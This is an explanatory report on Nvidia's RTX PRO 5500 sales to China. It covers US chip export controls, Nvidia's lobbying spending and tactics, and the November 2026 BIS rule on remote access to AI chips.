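Rubin's effect on the card's supply is less direct than these accounts suggest. TSMC makes Rubin chips on its 3-nanometer process, whereas the RTX PRO 5500's die uses an older process from the 5-nanometer family. The two can still compete for capacity, because TSMC has converted some of its 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production. The card competes more directly with the B300, which uses the same family of processes, and the RTX 5090, which uses the same die.

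Nvidia's priorities make commercial sense. Europa Press reports that the company puts its more advanced chips first because they have higher margins, and names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that use them. A rough comparison of sales per wafer, before defects, shows the incentive. The B300 contains two dies of about 800 square millimeters each, so a wafer provides enough for about 32 of them. The B300 price is an approximate industry estimate, and the RTX 5090 price is the one at launch:

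| Product | Products per wafer | Price | Sales per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About 32 | About $40,000 | About $1.3 million |
| RTX PRO 5500 | About 70 | $11,400 | About $800,000 |
| RTX 5090 | About 70 | $1,999 | About $140,000 |

The B300 also needs expensive memory and packaging, so the difference in profit is smaller than the difference in sales. But Nvidia still has good reason to favor data-center chips as long as it can sell all of them. Its limited output of RTX PRO 5500 cards is therefore partly a choice, which it would face under any export rules.

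After its losses on the H20 and the canceled RTX 6000D orders, Nvidia may still have been cautious about how many cards to plan. When it introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in September 2026, it could not be sure that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the card, and a company in that position would hesitate to reserve wafers for millions of them. The risk is smaller than with the H20, because Nvidia can sell the RTX PRO 5500 elsewhere and use the same die in other products. There is no direct evidence that this concern reduced production, but it is the most plausible way the curbs could have affected supply.

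### How the curbs raise demand

The effect on demand is much clearer, because the curbs push buyers from data-center chips to the strongest product that remains legal.

The curbs also make Chinese companies use more silicon for the same amount of computing. A capped RTX PRO 5500 has a performance density of about 6.4, compared with about 34 for the B300. The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. The card has about 1.9 GB/s per square millimeter, and the B300 has about 5 GB/s. By either measure, a Chinese company needs several times as much of TSMC's output to get the same result.

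But the curbs cannot explain the timing of the shortage. The known limits on workstation cards had not changed since April 2025, and the similar RTX 6000D had sold poorly under them. By the autumn of 2026, computing power had become scarcer in China. Beijing had also signaled it might ease its own import curbs, The News International reported, so demand it had held back could turn into orders.

Demand grew again after October. Downing reported in November that China was running short of both Nvidia computing power rented abroad and compliant cards. Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, and Washington then began requiring licenses for chips going to some data centers that serve Chinese companies. A company that can no longer rent B300s abroad has more reason to order workstation cards at home.

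Chinese companies found another use for the card. In early tests, ByteDance and others linked large numbers of the cards and concluded that they could handle the main stage of training for small AI models, according to 정. This may explain some of the increase in orders from 6 million to more than 10 million, along with the loss of rented capacity and the incentive to over-order.

Some of the unmet demand is now moving to Chinese makers. 정 cites a December Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would spend part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services on Chinese chips instead. That would relieve pressure on Nvidia's supply only as far as Huawei and its Chinese rivals can increase production.

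### Would looser curbs end the shortage?

If Washington allowed B300 sales and Beijing accepted them, orders for the RTX PRO 5500 would probably fall sharply. But Chinese companies would still be short of computing power, because they would be waiting for the same chips as American companies.

Very few H200 chips were also available when Chinese companies sought them after Washington moved to allow sales, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a publication of a Mexican university. Nvidia was giving priority to Blackwell and Rubin and had left only small quantities of the older H200 in circulation.

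The orders are large enough to matter to American buyers. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. The three companies' order equals about 8 percent of that annual figure, and the $70 billion that Bloomberg reported for all Chinese orders equals about 15 percent. If even half of the $70 billion went to data-center chips and Nvidia couldn't increase production, American cloud companies and AI developers would have to wait longer or pay more. That concern is behind proposals in Congress to give US buyers priority.

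These figures could overstate the effect, since some of the orders are inflated. Chinese companies already use Nvidia's best chips through data centers abroad, so if they could install those chips at home, some of their purchases would replace rentals. Higher sales could also persuade TSMC and memory makers to expand, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

Washington could instead make a narrower change, raising the limits for gaming and workstation cards while keeping the B300 out of China. That would fit Nvidia's complaint that the controls cover old gaming products. If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500, removing the cap could give each card up to about 40 percent more computing power without using more silicon. Nvidia would still make too few cards, but China would get more computing power from them, and Nvidia would not have to take any B300s away from American customers. Defenders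 of the curbs would object to that gain in Chinese computing power.

American buyers already compete with Chinese ones for some of Nvidia's output. At the prices above, Nvidia earns more than five times as much from a die in an RTX PRO 5500 as from the same die in an RTX 5090. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia has denied that it is ending production of the RTX 5090, but the company has a strong incentive to make fewer of them. The curbs protect American data-center customers from Chinese competition while increasing it for people who buy gaming and workstation cards. Allowing B300 sales to China would tend to shorten waits for gamers and lengthen them for American AI companies.

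## How had Nvidia lobbied on China sales before October 2026?

Nvidia had been lobbying Washington to let it sell more to China long before it called the export controls "outdated" in October 2026, and it often succeeded. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration abandoned one rule that Nvidia opposed, reversed another and opened the way for sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the RTX PRO 5500. Congress also dropped a measure that Nvidia opposed. These changes earned Nvidia very little in China, largely because Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying.

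### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The United States and 18 close allies could keep buying AI chips almost freely. About 120 other countries would each get a quota equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions, so the rule would have changed little about direct sales to China. Its main effect on China would have been to limit the chips that Chinese companies could obtain or rent through the countries with quotas.

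The same day, Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule "misguided", complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and praised the first Trump administration's approach. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Nvidia's lobbying was not the only reason Trump dropped the rule he inherited from Biden. The software company Oracle, the chip industry's trade association and several foreign governments had also objected to it, and Trump needed little persuading.

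### The H20: a restriction, a reversal and a 15 percent share

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the chip.

Nvidia warned investors on April 15 that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips in stock and materials it had promised to buy. These were hard to sell elsewhere because Nvidia had designed the chip for China. The charges did not include lost sales, which Nvidia put at $2.5 billion for the quarter that ended in April and about $8 billion for the next one. Demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss. Total revenue in that next quarter was $46.7 billion, up from $30.0 billion a year earlier (NVIDIA,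 2025).

Huang then lobbied Trump in person at the White House on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The timing suggests that the meeting also helped, and Huang's request may have succeeded because it came when Trump could get something from China in return.

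The licenses still took weeks to arrive. Huang saw Trump again on August 6, and the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department began issuing the licenses two days later. Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said on August 11 that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 "obsolete" and gave that as a reason it was safe to sell.

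The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law bars the government from charging a fee for a license application. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. Without one, the company did not know how to pay or whether paying would be lawful.

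The amounts turned out to be small in any case. Nvidia had said in August that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles cleared, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million. It sold about $50 million:

$50 million × 15 percent = $7.5 million

Even if all those sales fell under the arrangement, the government's share would have been less than Nvidia spends on research in a day.

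### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia next wanted to sell China a newer chip. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell processor, but in November he said he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States. On December 3, Huang met Trump and then Republican senators. He told reporters that Nvidia could not keep degrading the chips it offered China, because Chinese buyers would not accept them. The later order for the RTX PRO 5500 showed that they would accept a degraded chip, at least in a workstation card during a shortage.

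Trump announced on December 8 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government receiving 25 percent of the sales. The H200 was a compromise between the H20 and the Blackwell data-center chips, which remained off limits. Nvidia welcomed the decision as a "thoughtful balance".

This time the government used an import tariff to collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January 2026 rules require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before Nvidia may send them to China. In the same month, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for those that stay in American data centers. An H200 bound for China therefore incurs the tariff when it arrives for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports, so charging the tariff at this stage avoids the main legal objection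 to the H20 arrangement.

Nvidia also had to accept the limit on quantities and the checks on buyers that BIS set in January. In February 2026, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Beijing's resistance then kept sales down. By October, Nvidia had persuaded Washington to license the H200, a far better chip than the H20, but its largest reported Chinese sale was still of a card that needed no license.

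### Bills in Congress

The administration can change the export controls at any time, so members of Congress who distrusted Nvidia's influence over Trump tried to write limits into law. The GAIN AI Act was the first serious threat to Nvidia. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), it would have made Nvidia and AMD offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025.

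Nvidia openly opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025, the company said that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, so the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It also compared the bill to the AI Diffusion rule, and Huang told reporters on December 3 that the bill would harm the United States even more than the rule. Bloomberg Law reported that day that lawmakers had kept the bill out of the final defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* later confirmed this and added that critics in both parties were still pushing for restrictions.

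The victory was partial, because six weeks later BIS made exporters of the H200 certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. That is close to what the GAIN AI Act was meant to achieve, although BIS can drop its own condition much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group later introduced a House version. The bill would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One way to verify location is for the chip to exchange a signed message with a server whose location is known, while the server measures the delay. Even at the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip that takes a thousandth of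 a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server.

Nvidia publicly objected to more than the bill required. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that hidden controls in chips would give hackers a way in. The bill's main requirement was location checks, which need not include a switch that turns the chip off, so the argument does not settle the case against them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chips to be tracked. A legal duty to track chips would have strengthened Beijing's case for refusing them.

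By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. It was evidently willing to offer tracking as an option but opposed a requirement to build it in. The Chip Security Act was still pending in early 2026, when Nvidia listed it among the bills it was lobbying on, and there is no sign that the bill had become law by October.

Nvidia lobbied on two more bills in the same period. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority in January 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over a network, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 that month. It was not obvious how either would pass the Senate. Nvidia's disclosures list both bills but not its position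 on them, which federal law does not require lobbyists to report.

### What Nvidia spent

Reuters reported that Nvidia had spent nearly $1.9 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. The earlier figure is easy to reconstruct. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reported that the company paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, the year would come to:

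2 × $80,000 × 4 = $640,000

Nvidia seems to have relied entirely on outside firms in 2024. It built its own team of registered lobbyists the following year, which accounts for much of the increase.

| Period | Reported spending by Nvidia |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| First half of 2025 | Nearly $1.9 million |
| All of 2025 | $4.97 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |

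The total for 2025 comes from *Jensen Huang*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government. That total implies that Nvidia spent about $3.1 million on lobbying in the second half of the year, when the H20 licenses, the GAIN AI Act and the H200 were all under discussion. Quiver Quantitative, a data service for investors, puts fourth-quarter spending at $1.46 million. Nvidia spent $2.54 million in the first half of 2026, less than in the previous six months but about a third more than in the first half of 2025.

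The first-quarter figure for 2026 is the best documented because NVIDIA (2026) reported it in an official disclosure. The second-quarter figure is from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), in which Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, reviewed the same kind of filing.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined third-quarter total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, up 22 percent from the second quarter. This total is not a reliable basis for estimating Nvidia's share, because it implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which would count some money twice if the companies' own totals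 already included those fees.

Nvidia remained a modest spender on lobbying for its size, so money alone does not explain its success. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg figures of $26.3 million for Meta in 2025 and $17.9 million for Amazon. Nvidia spent $4.97 million, about what it earned in 12 minutes of that fiscal year. In the second quarter of 2026, it also spent less than Anthropic, which has campaigned for strict controls on chip sales to China.

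The figures are also only a rough measure of lobbying on China. Nvidia's disclosure for early 2026 covers energy, competition policy, defense and the computer industry as well as trade, and does not break down the $1.29 million by subject. Nvidia calculates the total using the tax code's definition of lobbying, as the law permits. That definition includes some state-level spending, but for decisions by federal agencies it counts only contacts with the most senior officials. The total may therefore exclude time that Nvidia's staff spend with the BIS specialists who draft chip limits.

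### Who did the lobbying

Nvidia's disclosure lists five lobbyists on trade, Finkle and four people who had worked in government. Stewart Barber served in the White House and the US trade representative's office during Trump's first term. Zachary Isakowitz was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden, and Flynn Rico-Johnson had advised Democrats in Congress. Between them, the five approached both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices.

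Nvidia also used two Washington lobbying firms, The Vogel Group and BGR Government Affairs, whose official filings list it as a client.

The people with the most access to officials were not on Nvidia's list. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick. Teter oversees the company's government affairs team from its California headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). Huang met Trump repeatedly and by mid-2026 had a seat on a White House advisory council on AI, as Issue One noted.

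Their absence from the list does not by itself mean that Nvidia broke the law. An employee has to register only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. A chief executive can talk to the president about export licenses several times a year and stay well below 20 percent, so the disclosures contain the least information about the meetings that probably mattered most.

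CBS News put the campaign that Teter helped run at nearly $10.5 million. That is more than twice Nvidia's own spending in 2025, partly because it includes the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board Teter has long served. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not account for $3.7 million of it. The gap is what remains after adding Nvidia's spending in 2025 to the association's:

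$4.97 million + $1.82 million = $6.79 million

$10.5 million − $6.79 million ≈ $3.7 million

CBS News may have counted a longer period. Adding the first quarter of 2026 for both organizations, and the second for Nvidia, brings the total to about $9.8 million. Either way, the sum covers more than Nvidia's lobbying on China, because the association also represents other chipmakers and lobbies on matters such as factory subsidies and research funding.

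### Was "outdated" a new word?

Nvidia had already called the curbs "outdated" in its September 2026 statement on the reported Chinese approval of the RTX PRO 5500. That is the company's first known use of the word about the curbs. Because the statement came before the orders became public, the October comment is better evidence of Nvidia's general position than of its reaction to the $35 billion order.

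Nvidia was already making the argument behind "outdated" in June 2023, when the Biden administration was considering tighter limits. Kress told investors then that a ban on data-center chip sales to China would permanently deprive American industry of the chance to compete there. Nvidia's complaint about gaming hardware, which it repeated in September 2026, goes back at least to Finkle's criticism of the AI Diffusion rule.

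The biggest change was in the target of Nvidia's criticism. Finkle had attacked the Biden administration directly, for its secrecy as well as its policy. Under Trump, Nvidia needed licenses from the government it was criticizing, and it became more careful. Calling a rule outdated suggests that it may have made sense once and that nobody now in office is to blame for it. That description suits the 2022 and 2023 limits, which Trump inherited, but it is less honest about the memory limit that constrains the RTX PRO 5500, because Trump's own officials imposed it in April 2025.

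A year earlier, Huang had blamed only US policy, but by September 2026 Nvidia was also criticizing Beijing. Blaming only Washington had become hard to sustain because it had agreed to license the H200, and Nvidia still could not sell the chip in quantity.

### A press comment is not lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the federal law that requires these filings, covers private communication with officials about legislation, rules and other government decisions. It exempts congressional committee testimony and statements a company makes to the public, including through the press. Nvidia therefore did not have to disclose its October comment, and the quarterly totals do not measure its public relations. Public comments and lobbying can still serve the same purpose, since an official may hear from Nvidia's lobbyists that the limits are too old and then read the same criticism in the news.

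NVIDIA's *Public Policy and U.S. Federal Lobbying Compliance* (2025) describes the aim of the company's lobbying as advancing the long-term interests of Nvidia and its shareholders. Looser export limits could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Nvidia, so it would call the limits outdated whether or not they were. Its claim therefore gives outsiders almost no evidence either way, but pointing out Nvidia's financial motive doesn't rebut its argument.

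Nvidia's opponents also have financial interests. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff it supported the bill too. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have gotten priority over Chinese customers. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the curbs hold back. Most companies on both sides have a financial stake, so that alone is not enough reason to dismiss their arguments.

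Nvidia's financial stake in China sales matters more for some of its claims than for others. Anyone can check when a published limit was set and how high it is. Nvidia's sales figures are harder for outsiders to verify, but its financial reports are more reliable than a spokesperson's remark because the company faces lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors. Its claims about what Chinese companies would buy under different rules deserve the most caution, because Nvidia profits if officials believe them and loses little if they turn out to be wrong.

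## Did US policy move toward Nvidia's position afterward?

In the six weeks after Nvidia's comment, US policy mostly moved away from the company's position. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the export controls to many foreign data centers that rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies. By early December, there was no sign that Washington had loosened or tightened the limits that apply to the RTX PRO 5500, and Chinese companies could still order millions of the cards.

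### Nvidia's quota for cloud companies

The first new restriction to become public came from Nvidia itself. The Financial Times reported on November 3 that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The report relied on five people familiar with the matter, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. The quota is based on services sold, not revenue, and applies only to new contracts.

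Nvidia's sales force and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction verbally. When AFP asked, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the quota, but said that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide."

Nvidia may have been limiting Chinese customers' access to its chips before it called the US curbs "outdated" on October 20. According to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the Financial Times report, the company had told data centers worldwide "in recent months" to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers.

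The quota does not strictly contradict the October comment, which was probably about the chips Nvidia may sell to China, not the ones Chinese companies may rent elsewhere. But it fits poorly with Nvidia's argument that the United States should keep Chinese developers on American technology, because a Chinese developer who can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has the same reason to learn Huawei's software as one who can't buy them in Shanghai.

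Nvidia had practical reasons to be cautious. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and US prosecutors had charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. Nvidia may have hoped to prevent a stricter legal limit by setting a mild one itself, but if so, the attempt failed within two weeks.

### Huang's resignation and the timing of the rule

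Huang resigned as chief executive early on November 12, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive. Chan's Associated Press story connects the new rule with the resignation, which followed news of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspected the former executive of spying for China, an allegation Beijing rejects.

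BIS announced the rule in a press release dated November 15, three days after Huang stepped down. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may well explain why the rule came out that week, but it's unlikely to explain the contents, because the rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and would be hard to draft in a few days. An alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the rule as "long-awaited".

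The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export controls itself. It gives no reason for the change. Nvidia's general counsel was in frequent contact with Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, so the White House may have wanted people further from Nvidia to handle the rule. Alternatively, BIS may have wanted to make clear that the decision was not its own.

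### Which data centers need a license

Before November, a Chinese company that could not import a B300 could legally rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley explains.

The new rule controls the chips that go into a data center rather than directly controlling the rental service. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under US arms embargoes. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask.

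A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect access, which should include computing power that a Chinese company rents through a reseller. Data centers and chip exporters must check who owns and controls their customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, gives the threshold for a significant volume as an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. Dividing this by the TPP of a single chip gives the number that a data center can make available to Chinese companies without a license:

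| Chip | TPP | Most chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | About 54,000 | About 222 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 |

Nvidia sells its largest Blackwell systems in racks of 72 chips, so 222 B300s would fill about three racks. The threshold is less than 1 percent of the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as one if a network links them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to computing power for "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer separately, a large data center could serve many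 small Chinese companies without a license.

The threshold is low enough to slow the training of a large model but too high to prevent it. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its large model of December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of about 2.79 million chip-hours. That took about 57 days. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so a Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could use 757 of them:

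2,790,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,690 hours, or about 154 days

The same training run would take five months instead of two if the smaller group of chips worked just as efficiently. A larger model would take even longer, and a company would have fewer chips left for the experiments that come before the main run.

BIS will review license applications for data centers above the threshold case by case. This is milder than the rule on direct sales of the B300, for which BIS presumes denial. The new rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. ByteDance and Alibaba both run enormous systems of this kind. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because companies can use the same chips to train language models.

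The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes after they leave the United States. An operator that later starts serving large Chinese customers needs a license at that point. Data centers that were already doing so before November 19 must obtain one within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

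### Five more countries and one repeal

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

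In the same document, BIS formally repealed the worldwide AI Diffusion rule, which Nvidia had attacked in January 2025. This was the one clear move toward Nvidia's position, but it changed little because BIS had never enforced the rule. The rule would also have limited chip sales to the five countries that now need licenses, so Nvidia still faces a new version of it in some important Asian markets.

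The rule should also make it harder for Nvidia's Chinese competitors to have AI chips made abroad. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center products, and the rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from a country such as China. This gives Nvidia some protection from competition, but not the access to China it has asked for.

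### Does the rule affect the RTX PRO 5500?

The rule probably does not restrict sales of the RTX PRO 5500. According to Morrison Foerster, it mainly covers chips in entry 3A090 and computers in a related entry, 4A090. The card is outside 3A090 if it has a TPP below 4,800 and counts as a workstation product. ByteDance could then install any number of the cards in China, or rent them in Malaysia, without triggering the new license requirement.

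The card's unpublished TPP matters more under the new rule. If Nvidia has not capped the card, its TPP is about 6,400 to 6,700 and it falls under entry 3A090. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located", including those in China, so any data center that supplied Chinese companies with more than about 1,800 to 1,900 of the cards would need a license. If BIS instead reclassified a capped card as a data-center product, the threshold would be at least 2,500 cards. Orders for millions of cards would require licenses in either case.

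Assuming that the card is exempt, the two sets of rules treat similar amounts of computing power very differently. At a TPP of up to 4,800 each, the 3 million cards in the October order have a combined TPP of up to 14.4 billion:

14,400,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 1,200

The order could therefore contain up to 1,200 times the computing power that BIS considers significant when a Chinese company rents it. Defenders of the rule could answer that rented B300s are much better for training large models. This fits BIS's stated aim to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. But BIS also says it wants to prevent certain chips from being used for "training or running" such models, and the buyers reportedly want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for running them.

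In the press release, BIS said that advances in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely, and that the new rule responded to this "evolving technological landscape". Like Nvidia, BIS argued that the controls had fallen behind the technology, but it concluded that they were too loose.

### What Nvidia told customers and suppliers

Nvidia quickly alerted its customers to the new rule. By November 17, it had warned them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, Morales reported. The warning may also protect Nvidia, because a supplier that has told its customers about the rule can more easily argue that it did not knowingly help them break it.

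A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia was reported to have told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (AFP, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The new license requirement is the likely reason, since these are four of the five countries BIS had singled out. A complete stop would go further than the rule, which exempts American companies' data centers there and lets other buyers apply for licenses. It might be a temporary precaution while Nvidia works out which customers qualify.

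### China's response

Beijing's tone hardened as the restrictions went from being imposed by Nvidia's sales teams to being imposed by the US government. Asked about the 51 percent quota on November 3, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report and hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". After the BIS announcement, China called the new rule "economic coercion", according to Chan. By November 18, a day before a planned meeting with President Xi Jinping, it was threatening "countermeasures" (Ferreira, 2026, *China threatens 'countermeasures'*). The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

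China could retaliate by blocking imports of the RTX PRO 5500, but that would mostly hurt its own technology companies, which had just lost some of their rented capacity. China had shown no sign of doing so by early December, when Chinese orders for the card were reportedly still growing.

Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers outside China and that it was still assessing the consequences. The company has money to look for alternatives, and Chan reports that its capital spending rose 60 percent to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the July-to-September quarter. But Alibaba cannot quickly replace rented B300s by spending more if it is not allowed to import them and Chinese makers cannot supply enough chips.

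Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was more definite. He told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next AI models. A listed company has little reason to exaggerate bad news to its shareholders, so his remark is evidence that the rule would hinder Chinese AI developers, as Washington intended.

Analysts quoted by the Associated Press thought the tighter controls would also speed up the shift to domestic chips that Lau expected, which supports Nvidia's warning about its Chinese rivals. Chinese developers may have less computing power for several years and then depend less on American suppliers.

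### Congress and the defense bill

BIS can quickly amend or withdraw its own rules. It is accepting comments on this one until January 19, 2027, and Nvidia and its cloud partners can use them to ask for a higher threshold. Legislation would be harder to undo. Morales noted that a bill was pending in the Senate, and in early December Congress was weighing chip provisions for its annual defense bill.

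Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so a measure that might never get its own vote in the Senate can become law as part of it. Nvidia had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's bill, when Huang could still lobby Trump and senators from a strong position. A year later, he was answering lawmakers' questions about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, so the company would probably find it harder to argue that Congress should leave the subject to the administration.

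### Did Nvidia still call the curbs outdated?

Nvidia repeated its complaint at least once after October 20, in its early November reply to Bloomberg about the card shortage, before Huang resigned. No known company statement from the following weeks uses the word "outdated".

Nvidia had an opportunity to repeat its criticism when it reported quarterly results on November 17, its first since the resignation and two days before the new rule was due to take effect. As quoted in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Kress praised the company's momentum and the launch of Rubin but did not mention China or the curbs.

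Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, 12 percent more than in the quarter it had just reported. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, described this forecast as excluding China, though it excludes only sales of data-center computing products there. Part of the growth comes from an extra week in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Even so, Nvidia will have trouble convincing Congress that the curbs are doing it serious harm when it can forecast record sales without its main Chinese business.

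The RTX PRO 5500 could still visibly affect Nvidia's accounts. Edge Computing, the business that probably includes the card, had revenue of $8.2 billion in the quarter. The $35 billion October order is worth more than four times that. Nvidia therefore had reason to avoid drawing lawmakers' attention to the exemption for workstation cards.

Nvidia's November 30 press release was more conciliatory than its October comment. The company made the same basic point, referring to limits that change as technology advances, but no longer called the curbs outdated.

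Nvidia's leadership was also unsettled. The board told investors on November 17 that it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), and the company had begun looking for a successor. Yet Huang seems to have returned within weeks. CBS News called him Nvidia's CEO when he testified to the Senate on December 3, and The Straits Times wrote of a "comeback tour". He still argued in his testimony that the world's AI should run on American technology.
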